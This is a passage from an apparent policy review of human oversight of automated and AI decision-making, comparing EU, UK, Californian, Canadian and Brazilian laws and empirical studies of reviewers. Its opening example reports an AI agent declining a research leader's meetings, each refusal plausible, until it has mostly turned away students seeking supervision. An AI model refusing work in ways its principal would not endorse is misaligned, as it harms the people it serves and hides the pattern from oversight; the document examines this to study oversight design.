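Their main example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It declines meetings for her, each time for a reasonable cause, such as a slot that is taken or a request that came late. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students who wanted supervision. She would never have endorsed that result, and no single refusal would have revealed it. An agenda that gave weight to her supervisory duties could have prevented it, and a weekly review could reveal it. The benefits agency might similarly forbid its agent to contact employers without consent, and require it to hand over any claim in which two sources disagree.

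Baum and colleagues map this scheme onto Article 14. Records that people can inspect correspond to the understanding and monitoring in 14(4)(a). An agenda expressed as reasons helps overseers interpret outputs under 14(4)(c). The ability to revise the agenda, technical limits, and triggers that bring a human back in all support the powers to override and stop in 14(4)(d) and (e). They make the deployer mainly responsible for writing the agenda, under Article 26, and the provider responsible for making that technically possible.

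The mapping leaves out Article 14(4)(b), on automation bias. This omission is significant because someone who reviews a week of an agent's work relies on logs and on justifications that the agent itself produced. If people over-trust a score, they may over-trust a fluent explanation at least as much. The scheme moves the caseworker's problem from decision to inspection, when she has more time but much more to read.

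Baum and colleagues offer a clearer account of who must answer. They hold that the person who sets the agenda owes an explanation for any harm within the scope of her role, even if she did nothing wrong, because she could have taken precautions. She is not automatically to blame, since she may be able to show that the agenda was reasonable or that she could not have known what was missing from it. If the agent ignored a sound agenda, the provider must answer as well. This account is closer to Bovens's idea of accountability than anything in Article 14, because it separates the duty to explain from blame. It also fits the managers who set the agency's rules much better than the caseworker who applies them.

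The theory has limits that matter for public bodies. It assumes a single person in charge, and Baum and colleagues say it would need further work to cover institutions, which most deployers of high-risk systems are. They also acknowledge that a documented agenda and regular inspections can become a formality that provides no real control.

The two papers disagree less than they first appear to. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that deployers can establish the control that Article 14(4) presupposes. Baum and colleagues show that some of that control could be exercised in advance, but judge that agents do not yet meet the conditions for this. They conclude that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent depends on those conditions, organisations should delay using the agent until the conditions can be met.

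## How other laws define and require human review

Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a person took a real part in a decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether people can control a system. Lawmakers elsewhere have borrowed from both, but they require very different work from the human. Under some laws, an organisation's other duties to the person affected depend on a reviewer's involvement. Others reserve certain decisions for a person or let people ask for a review afterwards.

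In February 2026, the United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. California's privacy regulator has written rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" (ADMT). Another California law, SB 1120, stops health insurers from letting software refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, gives people a right to a review but does not require a human to carry it out.

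| Law | Kind of mandate | Test of involvement | Who owes the duty | Remedy for the person affected | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Safeguards for solely automated decisions | "Meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision | Data controller | Information, a chance to comment, human intervention, a right to contest | 5 February 2026 |
| California ADMT rules | Notice, access and opt-out where software replaces human decision-making | Reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and can change the decision | Businesses under the state's privacy law | Opt-out, or in some cases an appeal to a human | Rules in force 1 January 2026; ADMT duties from 1 January 2027 |
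| California SB 1120 | Only a clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary | Licensed, competent professional considers the patient's own case | Health plans and insurers | Complaint to the insurer, then independent medical review | 1 January 2025 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Human decision on suspensions; review on request; regular evaluation | Decision "taken by a human being"; overseers with competence, training and authority | Digital labour platforms | Written reasons, review within two weeks, correction or compensation | Member states had to transpose it by 2 December 2026 |
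| Canada's federal directive | Human makes the final decision where the impact is high | Human intervention during the process and at the end | Federal departments | Whatever appeal or review already exists | April 2019 |
| Brazil's LGPD, Article 20 | Review on request | None; software may carry out the review | Data controller | Review, and an explanation of the criteria | September 2020 |

### When a reviewer's involvement removes other duties

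According to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, human review has two functions in UK law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and data protection law also requires organisations to offer it to people. As under Article 22 of the GDPR, a review before the decision can remove the duty to offer one afterwards.

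The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which introduced the new UK articles, defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The EU's data protection authorities had given a similar definition in their WP251 guidelines, but the UK has put it in a statute. The Act partly explains "meaningful" by requiring anyone judging the matter to consider how far the organisation reached the decision by profiling. This counts against the imaginary benefits agency, because its flags come from a score that predicts which claimants have lost entitlement.

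Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British organisation may generally let software make significant decisions, but must tell the people affected, let them comment on and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask. These safeguards apply whatever the legal ground for the decision, whereas the EU article leaves decisions authorised by statute to that statute's own safeguards. The UK kept stricter conditions for special-category data such as health records. Before the Act passed, Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that for all other data the Act would remove the right not to have significant decisions made by computers alone. A British claimant whose payments are stopped can still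 demand human intervention, but can no longer presume that a person looked at the case first.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, has given the most detailed account of the test so far. The draft guidance in its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five criteria. The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also have the training to understand the system's logic and limitations, and take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

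The ICO expects the reviewer to apply these criteria every time. Suppose the agency told its caseworker to examine 30 of the day's 300 files properly and let the rest through. She would have 15 minutes for each, and those suspensions would probably pass the test. The other 270 would remain solely automated, because the ICO does not count spot checks as review of the unchecked files. Review must also come before the organisation applies the decision, so reversing suspensions a week later would not count, and neither would the work of the analysts who designed the model.

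One of the ICO's examples is less strict than its criteria. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human-resources manager issues a warning after reviewing the data. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement without saying how long the manager spent on the review or whether he asked if the clock was wrong. An employer could reasonably conclude that reading the system's data is enough.

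None of this guidance is final. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. With Parliament's approval, ministers could also settle some of the questions by making regulations under Article 22D that specify when there is or is not meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to set a minimum standard of review, or to declare that a fairly limited procedure is enough.

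Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a stricter law. Its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, followed ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The committee concluded that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy AI, which are often less able to prevent harm. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), calls for clearer and stronger UK GDPR rules on automated decisions.

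The committee's call for an independent reviewer goes further than the ICO's criteria. As Crick explains, the system's output must not simply shape the reviewer's view. A caseworker could meet all five ICO criteria even if she saw the model's flag before reading the file. To satisfy the committee, she might have to read the file before learning that the model had flagged it, which is impossible if she receives only flagged files. The agency could mix in some unflagged files, but that would add to her workload.

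Rijo's (2026) *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* reports that the committee made 20 recommendations, including a dedicated AI Bill, an independent regulator and due diligence duties for both developers and deployers. The government had two months to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments, so for now the Act and the draft guidance remain the standard.

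California has put its test into the rules themselves. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. As Kegler Brown, a law firm, sets out the definition of human involvement, the reviewer must:

- "know how to interpret and use the technology's output" when deciding;
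- "review and analyze the output of the technology", together with whatever else bears on the case; and
- "have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis".

A business that meets all three conditions is not using ADMT for that decision. Otherwise, it must notify consumers, let them opt out and tell them on request how it used the technology. According to PYMNTS, these duties cover decisions on lending and financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Rijo reports that they apply from 1 January 2027.

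The regulator began with a much wider definition. In 2023 it proposed to cover any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part", according to National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November*. By November 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, meaning its output was a key factor. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, then asked for the opt-out to be limited to decisions made without human involvement, and the final rules include that limit.

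The difference is considerable for someone looking for a flat. If a letting company's software scores applicants and an employee reads each score with the application before refusing, the score is a key factor, so the 2024 draft would have given rejected applicants rights. Under the final rules they have none, provided the employee understands the score and genuinely analyses it. The final rules therefore do not cover a score that sways a careful reader, although software often influences decisions this way.

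Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* contrasts this with the Colorado Privacy Act, a general privacy law separate from the state's legislation on AI. The Colorado regulations distinguish three categories: decisions made by software alone, "human reviewed automated processing", and decisions in which a human gives the data or output meaningful consideration and can change the result. A person can opt out of profiling for important decisions in the first two categories, so a company cannot avoid the opt-out by adding a token reviewer. In the third, the company may refuse the opt-out but must still explain the profiling and the human's role in the decision.

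### How organisations classify their own decisions

The UK and California tests both leave the organisation to judge first whether its human involvement is sufficient. An article in the National Law Review tells businesses that they can use automated decision-making technologies and avoid the burdensome compliance work if there is sufficient human involvement. The advice is correct, and a business that hires qualified reviewers and gives them enough time has done what the regulator wanted. But a business can also save money by overestimating how well its existing reviewers meet the test.

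There is some evidence that British organisations do this, deliberately or not. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, reports that only 1 percent of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said they made solely automated decisions in 2024, though 10 percent of the largest firms did. The ICO notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" instead. It suggests that the figures are low because many systems retain some human involvement, and it finds that practice is inconsistent. In a separate survey, 84 percent of firms using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67 percent reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported and do not establish that the checks met the legal test.

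The ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The sample is too small to show how common this mistake is across the economy.

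Employers can easily overlook solely automated decisions in recruitment. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 100 applications before inviting ten people to interview. The law applies to each applicant separately, so the 900 whose applications nobody read have each received a solely automated refusal. An employer who thinks of the hiring round as one decision may miss this because a recruiter was involved.

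The UK's new regime should weaken one motive for this, since an organisation can now automate decisions openly if it provides the safeguards. But an organisation that doesn't want to tell people about its software, or hear from them, still benefits from saying that a person made the decision.

### Decisions that only a person may take

Under California's SB 1120, a health insurer's software may approve a doctor's request for treatment or recommend approval, but it may not deny, delay or modify care on the ground of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issue, may do that. The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

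This rule resembles the benefits agency's approval rule, but the reviewer must also be professionally qualified. It requires human review only where an error would harm the patient, so the insurer can automate approvals without making anyone wait longer. The insurer also cannot avoid other duties by adding a reviewer, because the duty to have one is unconditional. However, SB 1120 does not require a clinician when the insurer refuses a treatment because the policy excludes it altogether, since that refusal is not a judgment about medical necessity.

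Several states have since passed similar laws. Arizona's, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This requirement is closer to the Joint Committee's idea of an independent view than anything in California's law. It is also harder to enforce, because a director's agreement with the software doesn't show whether the director exercised independent judgment, and reporters have found insurers' doctors signing denials within seconds.

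Under Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, or any other decision of equivalent detriment. The rule has no exceptions for contract or consent. If the Dutch regulator's findings against Uber are right, automatic deactivations like those of 2018 to 2022 would breach this rule even if they fell within an exception in Article 22(2) of the GDPR. The directive binds platforms only through national law, so their obligations depend on whether each member state met the 2 December 2026 deadline for implementing it, and on the wording it chose.

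Article 10(5) does not say how the human should reach the decision, so a platform might argue that an employee who clicks "deactivate" 300 times a day has taken 300 decisions. A court would probably borrow from the case law on Article 22 and ask whether the employee had any real influence, but the text of Article 10(5) does not rule out the platform's argument. SB 1120 does, because it lists what the clinician must consider.

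In Canada, whether a human must make a federal decision depends on how much harm the decision could do. Before using a system, a federal department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels. At the two upper levels, where the effects are serious and difficult or impossible to reverse, people must be able to intervene during the process and a human must make the final decision.

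This is a sensible way to allocate reviewers' time. If the benefits agency were a Canadian department, it could let software correct misspelt addresses and have the caseworker review suspensions. But the department fills in the questionnaire itself, and a lower score saves it the cost of reviewers. Departments must publish their assessments, so outsiders can at least dispute the answers. The directive is also an internal government policy. It requires departments to tell people about any recourse they have but creates no new tribunal, so someone whose file no human saw would have to rely on the ordinary law of administrative fairness.

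### Review after the decision

Laws that require human review only on request differ mainly in what the organisation must do once it receives a request. Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires human intervention "on the part of the controller", so the reviewer is the organisation's own employee. The article sets no deadline and does not expressly require written reasons, though regulations under Article 22D could add such requirements.

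In California, a business need not let consumers opt out of automated decisions if they can appeal to a person with the authority to overturn them. According to another article in the National Law Review, that reviewer must understand the technology's output and consider the information the consumer submits. A tenant whose poor score results from somebody else's unpaid debt may prefer an appeal to an opt-out, since she can prove the error. An appeal is worse for an applicant who objects to being judged by software at all, because the software must judge her before she can appeal.

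The Platform Work Directive has the most precise procedure. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. If the platform restricts or closes the account, or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. Because these duties also cover decisions that a system only supported, a platform that has an employee approve each suspension still owes the worker reasons and a review. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the same approval might end the right to human review.

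Brazil, by contrast, dropped its guarantee of human review before the LGPD took effect in September 2020. As enacted in August 2018, the law gave people the right to have a natural person review decisions made solely by automated processing. A presidential measure removed the words "by a natural person" that December. Congress tried to restore the guarantee in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, arguing that it would make the business models of many companies, particularly start-ups, unworkable. Congress let the veto stand.

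A bank can therefore answer a Brazilian customer's request for review by running the application through software again. A second run with corrected data may produce the right result, but if the model is at fault, it will usually repeat the error. The customer can also ask for the criteria behind the decision, and if the bank refuses by citing trade secrets, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. Brazil thus no longer requires a human reviewer but has kept a forum that can examine the organisation. That is nearer to accountability in Bovens's sense than an employee's signature would be, although the audit depends on an authority with the staff and the will to conduct it.

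Under the UK's rules for the police, human review can replace the affected person's involvement instead of supporting it. A force may withhold the usual safeguards, including information about the decision, where this is necessary for reasons such as protecting an investigation or national security. Someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Secrecy may be unavoidable when a suspect would otherwise destroy evidence, but the reconsideration happens inside the force, and the suspect, who may not know about it, cannot add facts or challenge it.

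### The overseer's working conditions

Most of these laws describe the reviewer but cover little about her working conditions. The Platform Work Directive is the main exception. Article 10 requires platforms to have enough people overseeing their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override decisions. It also protects these people from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for overriding them. The benefits agency's caseworker has no comparable protection if her manager counts approvals and marks her down for leaving claims in payment.

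The directive also requires platforms to evaluate the overall effect of their systems' decisions on workers at least every two years, and to involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If an evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or stop using it.

The California Privacy Protection Agency dropped a draft requirement that businesses consider, in their risk assessments, whether a system needed human involvement. It also dropped a duty to identify certain policies, procedures and training for automated decisionmaking technology. The agency made these changes in response to public comments and further consideration, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025). Businesses can still take these steps voluntarily.

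Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, notes that duties to review government decisions have spread to US states including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana. Spatola, a social psychologist, argues that policymakers ask whether an official can technically intervene but neglect whether the official is in a position to judge. He wants agencies to check that staff can realistically scrutinize decisions under time pressure, and to test whether they still notice failures after working with a system for a long time. Of the laws compared here, only the Platform Work Directive comes close to requiring this, through its provisions on staffing and evaluation.

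### What an inspector could verify from records

The easiest requirements to check concern events and documents. An inspector can establish that a platform sent written reasons on the day it closed an account, answered a request for review within two weeks, and carried out an evaluation in the past two years. She can also look up a clinician's licence. In California, an insurer's letter telling a doctor that it has denied a request must give the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can then call and question an identifiable person, as premise 5 of the argument for mandates requires, although the name alone does not establish how much control that person had over the decision.

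A reviewer's authority is hard to check, because her job description may say that she can change any decision while her manager forbids it, as happened in some Polish job centres. An inspector would have to read internal messages and targets, and interview staff. A reviewer's knowledge is easier to check. The inspector can show her ten old outputs and ask what they mean, which would test California's first condition directly and with little effort.

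The remaining conditions, which are to "review and analyze", to exercise independent judgment and to take account of the data, all describe mental acts. A careful approval leaves the same final entry in the log as a careless one. The ICO has long tried to deal with this by making reviewers show their work. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) quotes the ICO's earlier view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" its outputs. In its 2026 draft, the ICO likewise tells organisations to record how the human was involved. However, software can now write a plausible reason for every approval, so a reason entered in a free-text box may be weaker evidence than it once was.

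Lawmakers can make human review easier to verify by requiring less of it. For the UK's intelligence services, the 2025 Act treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. An inspector could confirm that this opportunity exists by looking at the screen. But the test offers almost no protection, because an analyst who has never used the reject button would satisfy it as fully as one who uses it every day.

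An inspector can still use logs to find some failures under the more demanding tests, because a reviewer cannot take account of a document she never opened. Suppose 40 of the agency's 300 flagged files contain a document newer than the payroll data, and the log shows that the caseworker opened six of those documents. In the other 34 cases, she approved the suspension without seeing evidence that might have contradicted the model. The inspector can establish this without knowing what she was thinking or which of the 34 claimants were entitled to their money. If she had opened all 40 documents, the inspector could not tell from the log whether she had weighed them.

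## Whether human overseers catch wrong outputs

Premise 4 of the argument for oversight mandates is that overseers can notice bad outputs in practice and act on them. Even if a legislature gives overseers authority, training and a complete file, the premise fails if they seldom tell wrong outputs from right ones. Researchers have tested whether they do, using experiments and the records of organisations that use automated decision systems.

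### Green's survey of 41 policies

The best-known case against the premise that human overseers catch wrong outputs is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green collected 41 policy documents on how people should oversee algorithms in the public sector. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned two disputed kinds of American risk assessment, one used in criminal justice and the other in child welfare.

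Green sorted the documents by their main requirement. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, as Canada's directive does. Seven, including the WP251 guidelines, call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found the documents through searches for recent laws, academic articles and news stories, so the counts may not hold for oversight laws in general.

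He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies require. Some defer too much. London police officers checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. Others do harm by intervening. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Such an override is not always a mistake, because the judge may know something the score leaves out. But judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is much harder to defend.

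Policies that ask for "meaningful" involvement fared little better in the studies Green reviewed. In some, even explanations unrelated to how the algorithm worked increased people's trust. Automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight without realising it.

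Green's explanation is that oversight gives people a harder task than they had before. An agency adopts a model because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the staff to judge its predictions. This reasoning is strongest when the overseer and the model have the same information, and weaker at the imaginary benefits agency, where the caseworker may have an employer's letter that the model has never processed.

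Green also concluded that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts rearrest, when sentencing offenders. The court doubted the score's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges' discretion to deal with these problems. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it needs a better safeguard than a judge's ability to ignore it. He would instead require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they use it.

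This second conclusion depends largely on the first, since relying on overseers would be reasonable if they caught most errors. The first conclusion reflects the evidence available in 2022. Green himself mentioned contrary evidence from a study of child-welfare workers, and he left open how much better design could help.

### Recruiters and lenders in a European experiment

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, ran one of the larger tests on professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were drawn from 528 people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided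 how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well a person they had chosen performed.

The researchers had 460 of the professionals decide alone. Another 474 received grades from a "fair" system that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 received grades from a "generic" system that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the latter two groups which kind of system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

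The warning did not make the professionals more sceptical, since they followed the two systems equally often. They followed neither closely. Even when the overall grades of two applicants differed by two points, they picked the higher-graded one only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a system's advice, rather than automation bias.

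The generic system's bias still affected the results. Professionals deciding alone favoured women over men. With the fair system this preference disappeared, but the generic system led them to discriminate against women and against Italians. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality. So an overseer can disregard a system much of the time and still pass on its discrimination, because a small influence in the same direction across many decisions can change the overall pattern.

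The design limits what this shows about people's ability to detect errors. Most participants would have earned more by following either system than they did by their own choices, so they had no financial incentive to resist the discriminatory one. But few employers pay recruiters to resist discriminatory advice either. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and wanted more guidance on when to override the system. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

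Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people rely on AI selectively, when it supports what they already believe. In one such pair of experiments, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were told that either an algorithm or a human expert had made the prediction. The researchers found no automation bias. In the second experiment, which also varied the teacher's ethnic background, participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

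This pattern, called selective adherence, is a problem for oversight because a reviewer's average performance can hide it. A caseworker might catch half of the wrong flags against one group of claimants but only a tenth of those against another. Her overall record would look moderate, even though she gave the second group little protection.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. It did worse in decision tasks but better in tasks that involved creating something. When the AI outperformed the humans, adding a human lowered performance; otherwise, the combination did better than either alone.

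The survey supports Green's point about harder tasks, because agencies usually justify adopting a model by saying it outperforms their staff. If the survey's averages hold for agencies, human review of better models may reduce overall accuracy. But an average over many laboratory tasks doesn't show what happens in a particular office, and counting errors doesn't account for some being worse than others.

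### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The study that Green cited as an exception relied on a software fault. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing workers on its child-maltreatment hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The workers decided which calls to investigate. If the score for the risk of removal from the home was 18 or more, the screen marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Because of the fault, the screen sometimes showed the wrong score.

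In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did on 11,802 calls where they had a real choice. They found that workers used the score but didn't follow it blindly. The share of calls investigated stayed at about 45 percent after the tool arrived, but the investigations shifted towards families with higher scores.

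The workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They seem to have been right to do so, because after investigating, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

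Workers were worse at noticing when a score was too high. They investigated 66 percent of all the cases that the screen marked as mandatory and 57 percent of those it marked by mistake, which suggests that they recognised some of the mistakes. Below the highest range of scores, they showed little sign of correcting overestimates.

This matters for the benefits agency because its wrong flags are overestimates. The Allegheny workers may have found underestimates easier to catch because a caller who describes a toddler left alone gives them a clear reason to distrust a low score, while a call without alarming details is only weak evidence against a high one. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research that found the opposite pattern among Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to discount recommendations that were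 mistakenly harsh and follow those that were mistakenly lenient.

The Allegheny result also depends on a narrow meaning of "wrong". A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with correct data, but even a score based on correct data could still misjudge the family. Workers were well placed to notice this fault because the scoring software had often read past records as zero, and they could look up the real records in the county's database. They might have been worse at catching an error that the model had learned from its training data.

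De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original records was a key reason the workers succeeded. The workers also had time to inspect these records and had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people hired afterwards would do as well. The tool displayed only a numerical score, without reasons. Showing the data behind the score might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded workers that they did not need to look at the original records.

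*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by the research lab GroupLens, illustrates what such workers know that a score may not reflect. A researcher sat beside a social worker reviewing a report that a couple were using cocaine, had let their house become filthy and had left their one-year-old unsupervised. Their records showed past drug problems, but somebody who went to check found a clean house and a mother who had been sober for a year and was at home full-time. GroupLens argues that workers reduce racial disparities in algorithmic decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool's introduction and found that it had neither significantly reduced racial disparities nor made them worse.

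More recently, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of discussions among child welfare caseworkers in Douglas County, in the United States. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm put too much emphasis on past events and lacked context. These caseworkers were not rubber-stamping the scores, but the transcripts do not establish whether they or the scores were right.

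Whether overseers defer to a system or ignore it may depend partly on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasts of human behaviour, and automation bias in diagnosis, such as identifying a fault in a cockpit, where a correct answer exists and a person could in principle find it. The benefits agency's question, whether a claimant has a job this month, is closer to a diagnosis. Its caseworker may therefore be more likely to defer than the child-welfare workers were, although she also has a better chance of finding the right answer if she looks.

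All these tools produce a score, a grade or a match, so the findings may not apply to systems that write an argument for each decision.

### Advisers in Poland and doctors at Cigna

Advisers in Poland's employment services seemed well placed to catch mistakes in how jobseekers were categorised, and they could formally override a category. According to GISWatch, a civil-society publication on technology and rights, the advisers interviewed each person using a computer that scored each piece of data from 0 to 8, and the total determined the person's category, or profile. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 preset answers. Because the advisers had just spoken to the person, they could often tell when the answers fitted badly.

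Advisers in Poland had much less power to act on what they noticed. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's profile, and that the profiles often blocked people from particular kinds of help. About 2 percent of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third. Because changes were difficult, the number of changed profiles reflects that difficulty as much as how often advisers disagreed with the computer. A low number would therefore be weak evidence that advisers trusted the algorithm, and no evidence that the algorithm was right.

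ProPublica and The Capitol Forum examined internal documents from Cigna, a large American health insurer, and interviewed former employees. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022 through a system called PXDX, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The benefits agency's caseworker has ninety seconds for each file, which is 75 times as long.

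Cigna's PXDX system compares each treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which the company accepts it, and flags mismatches. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one recalled that signing fifty took ten seconds. A spreadsheet used as a monthly scorecard recorded how many cases each doctor had handled. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace of about 1.2 seconds per claim.

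Cigna disputes this account. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PXDX lets doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system exists to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody is refused care because reviews take place after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Members of Cigna's health plans have sued the company in federal court in California. The Hospitalist reports that they allege Cigna failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Their complaint also cites the 1.2-second average, but this does not confirm the figure. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

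If the figures are accurate, the doctors could not have exercised medical judgment on each claim. The figures do not show how many denials were wrong, since a matching list could be right most of the time without a doctor's review. In one case that ProPublica followed, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a patient's deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PXDX denial, so successful appeals would reveal only a small part of any errors.

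### When review adds errors

The benefits agency could end up with more wrong outcomes than before even if its caseworker improves on the model. The rates in the following example are invented.

Suppose that 3 percent of the day's 300 flags are wrong, so that without review nine claimants would lose money they are entitled to. The caseworker reverses 40 percent of the wrong flags, an average of 3.6 a day. She also reverses 5 percent of the 291 right ones, or 14.55, because some of them look doubtful. After her review, 5.4 claimants wrongly lose their payments and 14.55 wrongly keep them, which raises the total number of wrong outcomes from 9 to about 20.

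The caseworker is eight times as likely to reverse a wrong flag as a right one. But right flags outnumber wrong ones 32 to 1, so even if she rarely reverses a right flag, she makes four mistaken reversals for each correct one.

Whether the agency should keep her review depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let *c* be the number of times worse a wrongful suspension is than a wrongful continuation. Her review prevents 3.6 suspensions and causes 14.55 continuations, so it reduces the total harm if 3.6*c* is greater than 14.55, or if *c* is more than about four. More generally, let *e* be the share of flags that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong flags she reverses, and *f* the share of right flags she reverses. Review pays, leaving aside its cost in wages, if:

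*c* > (1 − *e*) × *f* / (*e* × *d*)

If her own rates stay the same, the answer changes with the quality of the model.

| Wrong flags out of 300 | Wrong flags she reverses | Right flags she reverses | Wrong outcomes after review | Review pays if a wrongful suspension is worse by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (10%) | 12 | 13.5 | 31.5 | 1.1 |
| 9 (3%) | 3.6 | 14.55 | 19.95 | 4.0 |
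| 3 (1%) | 1.2 | 14.85 | 16.65 | 12.4 |

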